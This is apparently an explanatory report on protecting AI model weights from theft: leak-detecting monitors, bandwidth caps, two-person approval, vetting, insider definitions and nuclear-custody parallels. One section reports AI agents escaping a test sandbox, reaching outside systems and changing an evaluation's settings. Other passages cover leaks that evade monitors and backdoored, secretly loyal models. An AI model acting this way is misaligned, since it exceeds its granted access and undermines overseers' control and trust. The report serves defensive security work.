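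Their own test combines weak evidence from many responses. It first uses trusted traffic to estimate how often an honest response contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. Suppose the answer is 10 per cent. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and treats each new response like a bet. At the largest stake allowed, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

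0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow on honest traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, and honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitor runs. Adding the same allowance for the initial estimate being too low brings the overall limit on false alarms to 1 per cent. If a compromised server produced such mismatches in half its responses, each pair of responses would typically multiply the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and the score would pass 200 after about 11 responses. The full version runs seven such scores with different definitions of an unlikely mismatch, sets each stake from earlier responses, and averages the results.

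Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the compromised server did not have the seeds, the monitor detected all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, usually within 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms on the matching honest traffic.

A server that knew the seeds was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the monitor missed nearly every stream at every leak rate tried, up to about 0.03 bits per token on one of them. The test streams were only 250 responses long, so the experiment does not show whether longer monitoring would have helped. A service that sent a trillion tokens a day and leaked about 0.03 bits per token in every answer would take about nine months to leak a 1 TB file. That may be slow enough to protect a large file, but a 256-bit key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and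 colleagues accept that the method cannot stop such small leaks.

Both of these models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts. Their honest traffic contained three to four times as many mismatches as that of the other two, which made tampering harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but the result suggests that a company could improve detection by making its computations more repeatable. It would also have to recalibrate whenever customers' prompts or its own software changed, because the 1 per cent limit holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used for the estimate.

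### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among its main security additions and calls them experimental, whereas many of the others follow established practice. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which Anthropic says also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

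As Anthropic describes them, its bandwidth controls rely more on detection than the cap in the draft SL5 standard does. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. The company said it expected to reach limits low enough that removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even from badly compromised systems. It also said the controls were a step towards moving weights to networks with no outside connection, which might eventually be necessary.

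In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again put bandwidth controls first in its list of notable measures. It said they made large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but did not claim they would prevent it. The ASL-3 protections as a whole are not meant to stop states that target the company with new methods of attack, or insiders who can get access to systems that process weights.

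The bandwidth controls were still in place in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. It lists them among ten measures. Inference verification is not on the list, although Warr, who co-authored both studies of the technique, works at Anthropic. The company withheld its caveats on six of the ten measures and did not say which six, so the bandwidth controls may have weaknesses that it has not made public. None of these accounts gives the permitted rate, which people outside Anthropic would need to calculate how long a theft would take.

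## Who may authorise access, and which insiders the rules cover

A company needs people who can raise the outbound cap, release a checkpoint or grant an exception at any hour. Any of these powers could undo the defences described so far, but the company can choose who holds them and limit what one holder can do alone.

### Two people for each release

Dual authorisation, also used in handling nuclear weapons, is the two-person rule for sensitive actions. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves each company to list the actions that need it, emphasising covered models and the keys that protect them. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Thiergart and colleagues consider the two-person rule particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against a sophisticated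 adversary.

How much a second approval helps depends on who can give it. Suppose a company has five custodians, each with an invented 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 0.1 per cent. If both approvers must be custodians, an attacker needs to compromise two of the five. But the draft requires only one approver to be a custodian, so the company could let any of 50 other employees give the second approval. If those employees each carry the same 1 per cent risk, the chance that an attacker controls enough accounts rises to about 2 per cent, 20 times as high.

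These figures cover stolen accounts and disloyal staff, but not honest approvers who have stopped reading what they approve. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to collude. Rotation also keeps approvers alert, but it gives more people the power to approve each year, which raises the risk again.

### Grants that expire

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company had built to send each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Several people had to approve access to storage that held model weights, and that access expired after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would meet a user's need, and people checked its suggestions. OpenAI called the description a snapshot and expected the system to change, so the paper is evidence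 only of how the company worked in 2024.

Anthropic published similar plans in October 2024, which remain in the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It intended to replace permanent high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carried the fewest possible permissions. Each grant would require a hardware authentication device, a stated reason and an employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding.

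Suppose 50 people each need direct access to the weights for eight hours a month. With permanent access, their accounts have 36,000 account-hours of access a month (50 × 720). With temporary grants the total is 400, about 1 per cent as much, so an intruder who takes over an account at a random moment will usually be unable to reach the weights. A patient intruder could still wait for the next grant, or request one in the owner's name. Approvers should therefore confirm unusual requests with the person directly, through a channel that does not depend on the account.

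OpenAI wrote that exceptions to its controls are sometimes vital for research, and acceptable if other safeguards compensate. Exceptions also need an end date, because one that never expires amounts to permanent access.

### Keeping the rules away from the people who want the model

In a modern data centre, the rules for releasing weights are files that software reads. A researcher who could edit those files could release the weights without anyone's approval.

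In 2024, OpenAI required several people to approve changes to the code that defined its research infrastructure before they took effect. Software also enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so a change made directly on a machine should not have lasted long. OpenAI did not say which teams the approvers came from, while Anthropic planned to have its security team review infrastructure changes.

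A company could go further and divide the powers completely. Security engineers would write the release rules but could not request weights. Custodians would approve requests under those rules but could not change them, and researchers could neither approve requests nor change the rules. Auditors could read every record but not change any. A start-up with six security staff would struggle to fill all these posts, and people who cover for one another during holidays can gradually accumulate powers the company meant to separate. Expiring grants also help here, because the temporary powers lapse when the holiday ends.

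### Five levels of vetting and monitoring

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail, but the draft gives the main differences:

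| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper again | More intensive | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
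| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with referees | More intensive again | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of all work on compartmented systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

Everyone fills in the disclosure form, which is modelled on the one for US security clearance applicants. The company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. Custodians are rechecked only five months sooner than junior office staff, so at the top level the company must rely mainly on monitoring between screenings.

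Monitoring is also the part of the scheme that faces the most legal obstacles. NIST's guidance cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. It recommends using personnel records to spot such trouble, but warns that this raises serious privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such monitoring is feasible in Illinois or in California, where much of the industry is based. They also have no settled way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

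The physical rules could require more custodians than a company would like. In the March 2026 draft, only SenL-5 staff may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff per site once holidays are included. A company with three sites would need at least 27 people at a level meant for a few custodians. It could reduce the risk by letting most of them enter a building but not approve a release.

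The protected areas in that draft also include offices where staff use the SL5 network, so ordinary researchers would need a custodian's clearance or a permanent escort. Thiergart and colleagues updated the standard on 4 June 2026. The revised screening rule in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* refers only to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which far fewer people need.

The revised rule also offers two ways to vet the people at the top. A company could partner with a government, which would use its own powers to investigate staff, or apply the five levels itself. The task force thinks the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new laws. Gekker and colleagues also favour something close to a government clearance, which examines a person's whole life for signs of unreliability or vulnerability to foreign pressure. They add that a company with cleared staff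 could see classified intelligence about the threats it faces.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of support, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The journal also relays a report that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected. Such a ban would be easy to administer, but it would exclude people by nationality, when many of the people who build these models are foreign, and it would not address the risk of citizens taking bribes.

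### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays their account. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who had joined the company in July 2025, had hidden it there two days earlier after looking up meeting rooms and calendars. They say security cameras recorded the engineer on several dates near the room, which the engineer was not authorised to enter. On 5 October OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identity card.

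According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer was arrested on 9 October. When the case was reported in mid-October, the charge was an allegation in a criminal complaint, the engineer was presumed innocent, and the defence had asked the public to withhold judgement. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes the accused as a former product team member.

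The allegations concern speech, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone touched model weights. Encrypted storage and limits on outbound data help protect weights, but they don't stop someone from recording a meeting. Know-how is harder to secure than weights because, as RAND points out, it is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that the episode shows why AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access. If the allegations are true, the cameras and the staff who searched the room worked better than the controls on who could enter it. Eavesdropping on meetings could also put weights at risk indirectly by revealing who their custodians are.

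### Are a cloud company's engineers insiders?

AI companies rent many of the machines that run their models, so people employed by other companies have physical access to hardware that holds the weights. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to protect against these people but could not do so.

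Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's public statement of its safety commitments, listed "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees" among the attackers that its ASL-3 protections should withstand. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

Habryka argued that Anthropic's models run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an espionage team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with such access is extremely difficult, as the section on checkpoint storage described. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was not secure against a group on its own list, unless the hosts' staff counted as insiders.

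Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka later reported that Clinton had also pointed to an amendment of 14 May 2025. The amendment widened the policy's explicit exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to sophisticated insiders in general.

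Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said outright that an attack of this kind was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and thought a US government definition supported this reading. He argued that such people pose similar security problems wherever they work, and that companies have their own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the level of AI capability at the time. His main worry about the models of that period was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

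Habryka gave a 6 per cent chance that one of the three cloud companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected to the wording. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that few people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic's own staff outnumbered them. But the policy's test was access to the *systems* that process weights, and someone who maintains a data centre may have that access without permission to read a model.

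Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better. The policy listed "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams" as separate groups, and few readers would guess that a corporate espionage team stops counting as one when its members work for the company hosting the weights. Karnofsky's view of the danger may still be right, and he said he would press for clearer wording. The two readings require very different security. If the host's staff count as outsiders, a company that promises security against outsiders needs hardware that protects the weights from the machine's owner. If they count as insiders whom the promise excludes, the company can rely on contracts and on the host's wish to keep its reputation.

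Other definitions fall between the two. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts employees and contractors with privileged access as insiders, and notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by classifying people according to their access. Under their draft, a supplier's developers also receive sensitivity levels, and a custodian must escort any visiting technician, regardless of employer.

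Anthropic replaced the disputed version in February 2026 with a complete rewrite that relies on published roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. A risk report that claims weights are safe from outsiders has the same ambiguity as the old policy if it doesn't specify whether the hosts' engineers count as outsiders.

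### AI agents with staff permissions

AI agents are insiders too. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI said that agents had also run commands on its own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search its own test records, where it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

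These incidents happened in or around tests of the models' hacking skills, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary research. They do show that an agent can have more access than someone meant to give it. An agent should therefore have only the permissions its task requires, even if the researcher who started it has many more.

Each part of the staff scheme, including background checks, has a substitute for AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review before a model enters internal use, automated monitoring of what it does there, and software that confines it or blocks its actions. Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because a company can record every word an agent writes and every command it runs without breaking a privacy law.

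Requiring several approvers gives less protection when they are AI agents than when they are employees. Employees have different histories and weaknesses, but the agents may all be copies of one model, and a flaw in that model, or a backdoor that someone planted in it, would be present in every copy. Two copies therefore should not count as two approvers, and no model should approve a request from another copy of itself. Different models are somewhat more independent, but developers train them in similar ways, and the same trick may fool both. This is another reason for both of the final approvals to come from people.

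### Who controls an automated custodian

A program that releases keys under fixed rules cannot be bribed or threatened, and it checks the four-hundredth request of the day as carefully as the first. It still leaves people in charge of the weights, though they may be different people from the named custodians. Several groups could open an automated vault:

- staff who can change its rules
- staff who can approve a new version of its software
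- holders of enough shares of the master key
- administrators who can create accounts and make them approvers.

OpenAI's 2024 system used Microsoft's Entra ID service to verify users' identities, and access to the stored weights also went through Microsoft's cloud. Custody of the weights therefore depended partly on systems that Microsoft operated, which raises the question of whether Microsoft's staff count as insiders.

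A vault is only as secure as the easiest of these routes. Suppose that releasing a checkpoint takes two of five custodians, but any two of 200 engineers can approve a change to the release rules. If each person has the invented 1 per cent risk of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least two compromised custodians is 0.1 per cent, while the chance of at least two compromised engineers is about 60 per cent. The second figure is too high, because two compromised engineers might not be working for the same attacker, but any sensible adjustment would still leave it well above the first.

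A change to the rules should therefore need at least as many approvals as a release, with the approvals coming from people in a different department. A company could also wait three days before applying any change that weakens the rules, tell every custodian and auditor about it, and let any of them stop it. Changes that tighten the rules could take effect at once. If the delay stalled the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example, it would waste $1.44 million. Managers would press for a way round the delay during every serious fault, which is one reason to keep routine settings out of the protected rules.

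If the custodian is an AI model that judges requests, whoever trains its next version also has power over it. The company then has to guard the custodian's weights and approve its training runs as strictly as it does for the models the custodian protects.

### What would bind executives

A company's executives appoint, pay and promote the people who are supposed to refuse them access. The SL5 draft formally treats executives like everyone else, attaching a sensitivity level to each position according to its access, so a chief executive without SenL-5 needs an escort. But the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Anthropic's 2024 plans placed its security programmes under a council sponsored by its executives, which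 is a good way to get security teams a budget but does not constrain the executives themselves.

Leaders who already direct what a company's models do have little reason to steal them, so the greater danger is that they use a model without any record or have staff alter it in secret. *AI Integrity* (2026) examines backdoors and secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve a particular person or group. A model with such a loyalty could help that person or group keep power while appearing to work for everyone. The paper proposes four kinds of defence: securing the systems that hold weights and training data, auditing the data, examining the finished model, and detecting and blocking harmful behaviour in use.

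These controls would work well against a rogue engineer. Whether they would work against an executive depends on who carries them out, because a manager who can order a secret change can also order the auditor to ignore it. At least one person with the power to refuse, or to see the results, has to be outside management's control.

Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. In February Anthropic widened the channels for staff to report breaches of the policy and adopted rules against retaliation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers give regulators evidence about their defences against insiders confidentially,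 since publishing it could help an insider. These measures all help outsiders find out what happened, but none lets them stop a release of weights while it is under way.

A company that wanted a stricter limit could give an outside trustee a veto over changes that weaken the vault's rules, and make the trustee's key share necessary for rebuilding the master key. It would also send the trustee a copy of each log entry as it was made, so that nobody inside the company could later erase that copy. The veto should not cover everyday jobs, because a trustee could neither understand them nor approve them quickly enough. The trustee would still become a target for bribery and could delay recovery from a disaster, so the company would need an equally independent deputy.

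The veto would cover only what is in the vault, so executives who control the chips, staff and payroll could have another model trained outside it.

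## What nuclear material custody teaches and where the comparison fails

Long before AI companies faced a similar problem, nuclear plants had to let staff handle material that none of them should be able to steal. Armies had to keep soldiers ready to use nuclear bombs while preventing them from doing so without orders. Some writers now propose the resulting rules as a model for AI, although those rules have failed several times.

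### How a plant accounts for its plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from nuclear energy to weapons. Operators divide their sites into material balance areas, within which they can measure the material that enters, leaves or stays. From time to time an operator takes a physical inventory by counting or measuring all the material in the area, and inspectors verify the result. They look above all for the loss of a significant quantity, which the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

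The accounts depend on one sum, called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

For a store of sealed containers, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. A plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid rarely gets exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and ducts. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 570 kg at the end. Its MUF is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 570 = 30 kg, almost four significant quantities. But if the measurement uncertainty is 1 per cent of the year's receipts, it comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the 30 kg may not be missing.

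The plant would need far better measurements to detect the loss of a single significant quantity (8 kg). For a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would have to cut the standard error of its balance to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the year's receipts.

A monthly inventory makes it easier to catch someone who takes a lot at once, because a 1 per cent measurement error on a month's 667 kg is only 6.7 kg. It helps less against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, the removal of small amounts over a long period. The operator can look for that by adding up the monthly results, but the errors also add up, over a year, to about 23 kg if they are independent and to 80 kg if the same faulty scale causes all of them.

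If a container's seal is intact and the cameras recorded nobody opening it, inspectors can accept the last measurement instead of measuring the contents again. A reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings, and if its core has stayed under seal, the yearly check can leave out the fuel inside. Inspectors call this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". According to *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, an article in a nuclear newsletter, a break in the chain is a reason to pause work until the operator has reconciled the balance.

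How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly someone could use stolen material. The IAEA estimates that making bomb components takes seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

### The theft at Luch

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer, stole 1,538 g of highly enriched uranium from Luch, a research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing the uranium, recording it and handing it out to research teams. He told the American television programme Frontline in 1996 that inflation had made his salary almost worthless and that he wanted money for a refrigerator and a stove.

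From May to September, Smirnov took 50 to 70 g of uranium at a time while his colleagues were out of the room. The plant accepted that about 3 per cent of the uranium would be permanently lost in processing. Smirnov said that a careful worker lost less, which left about 1 per cent a month that he could take unnoticed.

The published figures are mostly consistent. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp's analysis from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, counts 25 to 30 removals, which would average 51 to 62 g each. Camp also puts the total removed at 1 per cent of the plant's material, whereas Smirnov spoke of 1 per cent a month. Both can be right if Camp means the uranium processed during those months, about 154 kg, rather than the plant's whole stock.

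The accounts never revealed the loss. Police arrested Smirnov at a railway station in October while he was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer. He said the police were after neighbours he had stopped to greet, who had stolen batteries from their factory. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, they suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In either version, nobody was looking for uranium. The theft was the first of at least seven clear cases between 1992 and 1994 in which authorities recovered stolen weapons-usable material that seemed to come from the former Soviet Union.

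The stolen uranium contained at most 1.4 kg of uranium-235, about an eighteenth of a significant quantity. A plant that investigated only losses of a full significant quantity would have missed the theft too, and Camp suggests that plants set much lower limits.

Thefts could also go unnoticed in the accounts of plants other than Luch. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) reports what Russian prosecutors found across the industry. A store at Luch kept its product in unmarked containers, and the plant measured enriched uranium only at the end of the processing cycle. At the Mayak plant, the accepted loss was between 0.08 and 0.85 per cent of an output measured in tonnes. At the upper figure, 8.5 kg could go missing from each tonne within the accepted loss, which for plutonium is more than a significant quantity. At Chelyabinsk-70, a storekeeper stole 5.5 kg of uranium-238, which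 is not bomb material, and investigators could not establish a shortage because nobody had taken an inventory.

Camp thinks a two-person rule would probably have helped at Luch. Under such a rule, nobody may be alone with the material, and each person must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. Smirnov worked alone and kept the records of the uranium he was stealing.

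### Who held the American bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American nuclear weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than to the armed forces that would use them. Only the president could order the commission to hand weapons over. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), recounts how the armed forces spent the next two decades trying to change this.

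In 1948 the committee that linked the military to the Atomic Energy Commission said that the custodian of nuclear weapons would account for them, protect and inspect them, make some repairs, and make them available for training and scientific study. Officers argued that whoever commanded the troops should also control their weapons, and that crews could not rely on bombs they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that inspecting them helped scientists improve them. President Truman left custody with the commission that summer, citing, among other reasons, public policy and the close relation between custody and weapons research.

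The commission then lost custody in stages:

- **1950.** Truman let the military hold bombs without their nuclear components, first for training and then at overseas bases and on aircraft carriers. The nuclear components stayed with the commission in the United States.
- **1951.** He gave the Air Force a small number of nuclear components, which it moved to Guam.
- **1959.** President Eisenhower transferred every weapon already placed with military units, including the most powerful.
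- **1967.** President Johnson transferred the rest of the finished weapons.

Each step had a practical reason. The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, and the time allowed for decisions shrank from hours to minutes.

Even before these transfers, the commission relied on the military to look after the bombs it was supposed to keep out of military hands. Around 1950, one of its permanent storage sites had 11 civilian employees and roughly 500 military staff, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. In 1951 at least one commissioner considered civilian custody "an empty concept". By 1957 military officers were acting as the commission's custodians for high-yield bombs stored with the armed forces.

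### Weapons that their holders could not use

When the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, American law still required American custody. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), this meant that anyone without authorisation would have to commit "an act of force" to get a weapon or information about it. Where they could, American custodians kept back a part the weapon needed to explode, such as its nuclear capsule or arming plug, and inserted it only after receiving and authenticating an order.

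This was harder to arrange for aircraft on alert, which had to take off within minutes. In 1960 two members of the congressional committee on atomic energy disagreed with the Pentagon, and with each other, about who had custody of an American bomb on an allied plane. Representative Holifield thought the United States kept custody while an American soldier guarded the plane on the ground, and lost it when the plane took off. Senator Anderson thought custody became joint as soon as the bomb was on the plane.

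Coded locks gave governments another way to let someone hold a weapon without being able to use it. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Some later versions encrypt information needed for detonation and disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Klyman and Piliero write in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too.

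### A ledger that balances after a theft

A vault's ledger can be more exact than the accounts of any plutonium plant, because checkpoints are separate items and each has its own fingerprint. But the ledger cannot reveal a theft. Suppose a thief removes one container from a plutonium store, and another thief copies one checkpoint from a vault that began the month with 116:

| | Plutonium store (containers) | Vault (checkpoints) |
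|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 116 |
| Additions | 10 | 7 |
| Recorded removals or deletions | 8 | 5 |
| Stock that should remain | 122 | 118 |
| Stock counted after the theft | 121 | 118 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 | 0 |

Stealing a container of uranium leaves the store one container short, but copying a checkpoint leaves every file in the vault, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Recovering a stolen checkpoint also helps less than recovering stolen uranium. The police could weigh Smirnov's uranium to see how much they had recovered, but they could not tell whether someone who stole a checkpoint had made another copy. They also would not have weeks to find the checkpoint, because a thief with the right machines could run the model as soon as the file was loaded.

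The formula is more useful if the company counts the readable copies it has allowed to exist. Releasing a key to a job creates one, and erasing the weights when the job ends removes it. Suppose three jobs were running at the start of a month, the vault released 40 keys, machines confirmed 38 erasures, and four jobs were running at the end. Then 3 + 40 − 38 − 4 = 1, so one copy is unaccounted for. This count would catch a machine that never erased its weights, provided the software that confirms erasures is reliable, but it would miss a copy that someone made during an approved job.

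*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* argues that weights are the wrong thing to count. It proposes tracking each AI system's identity, capabilities and line of descent, with an entry whenever someone creates, splits, merges or retires an agent. This would help a company with thousands of agents know which ones it was running. But a stolen model running on someone else's machines would be missing from that ledger too.

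Outgoing data is more like plutonium powder than sealed containers, because the company can explain most of it but never quite all. Luch shows the danger of setting the allowance for unexplained losses as a percentage. For the busy service described earlier, an allowance of 0.5 per cent would let a thief take 10 GB a day. Camp notes that the IAEA recommends basing a plant's loss limits on the amount needed for a weapon. The equivalent for a model is the size of its compressed weights. If those come to 100 GB and the company wants to protect them for two years, it has to keep unexplained output below an average of 137 MB a day, or 0.007 per cent of the traffic. It should also keep a running total for the life of the model, since a thief could stay under a limit that reset every month.

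### Which nuclear practices carry over

Seals work on any physical object, so a company can seal and film a server rack, a portable drive or a security module just as a nuclear plant seals a drum of plutonium. The closest equivalent for the files themselves is a digital fingerprint, but it cannot show whether anyone has read them. Surveillance also needs testing. According to Mytsykov, when Russian soldiers tried to carry material out of a factory in an arranged test, guards let through one in every two or three.

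The two-person rule can also be applied to computers, but it is harder to enforce when the work happens in software. At Luch, a second person in the room could have seen Smirnov fill a vial. Someone watching a training job would see only what the software displayed, so the second person has to check the code before it runs. The rule works best for simple physical acts, such as removing a drive or replacing a security module, where an observer can tell what is happening.

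American law after 1946 separated the people who held the bombs from those who would use them, but not from those who designed them. Los Alamos worked for the commission, and Truman counted the link between custody and research as an advantage. At an AI company the researchers both design and use the models, so the custodians have to be separate from the research teams altogether. The Luch case supports keeping those who handle the material away from the records. The commission came to have 11 employees among 500 soldiers, and custodians who rely on the training team to operate the vault may likewise end up with custody in name only.

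The 1948 list of the custodian's duties included providing access for scientific study. A company could likewise judge its custodians partly on how quickly they arrange safe access for interpretability researchers.

Encrypting weights is much like putting a coded lock on a bomb, because a thief without the key or code cannot use what was stolen. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a strategy in which people can copy weights but cannot use them without authorised hardware. A company can also divide a key among several holders, which resembles storing the capsule apart from the bomb.

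A permissive action link can keep a bomb locked for its whole service life, but a model's weights must stay unlocked while it is in use, and anyone who copies them then gets a version with no lock. The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would come closer to a permissive action link, because it would run the model without releasing readable weights. They suggest that such modules could also help countries verify one another's promises about where a model runs and who can use it, but they do not consider hardware custody a complete solution.

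The argument about Anthropic's cloud hosts resembles the one about bombs on allied aircraft, since in both cases one party owns the weights or bombs and another controls the servers or aircraft that carry them. A lock of this kind would let the host hold the weights but not use them.

According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip, which produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. A company could count these chips as nuclear facilities count sealed containers, and notice if one were missing. It would still have to protect the original weights file used to make them.

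### Counting chips and places

AI chips suit nuclear-style accounting better than weights do, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the strongest nuclear inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure. An earlier IAEA system focused on sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much wider powers.

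Baker argues that rules on large training runs could be about as easy to verify as nuclear agreements, if engineers first develop secure ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than what countries already accept for nuclear sites. But uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they emit radiation, which chips in a warehouse do not.

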